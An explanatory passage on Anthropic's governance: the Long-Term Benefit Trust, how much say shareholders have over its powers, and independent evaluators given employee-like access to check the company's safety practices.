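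The company also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust. Its trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, and their expertise includes AI safety, national security and public policy. Anthropic designed the trust to eventually choose a majority of the board, and the board could replace a chief executive who broke the pledge. But Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

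Olson (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei can't always have his way*, complains that Anthropic wants Wall Street's money without giving investors much say. Having little say may be bad for investors, but it makes the promise to resist them more believable. It also means that shareholders who wanted more caution could do little if Amodei and the board decided to hurry.

Outsiders may learn more from the independent evaluators who have begun working inside Anthropic. In September, Amodei committed the company to giving them access much like an employee's, so they can check its safety practices and report incidents. They could find out whether a delay was real and how staff used the time. Anthropic takes part voluntarily for now, and Amodei has asked for legislation requiring every frontier AI company to accept such evaluators.
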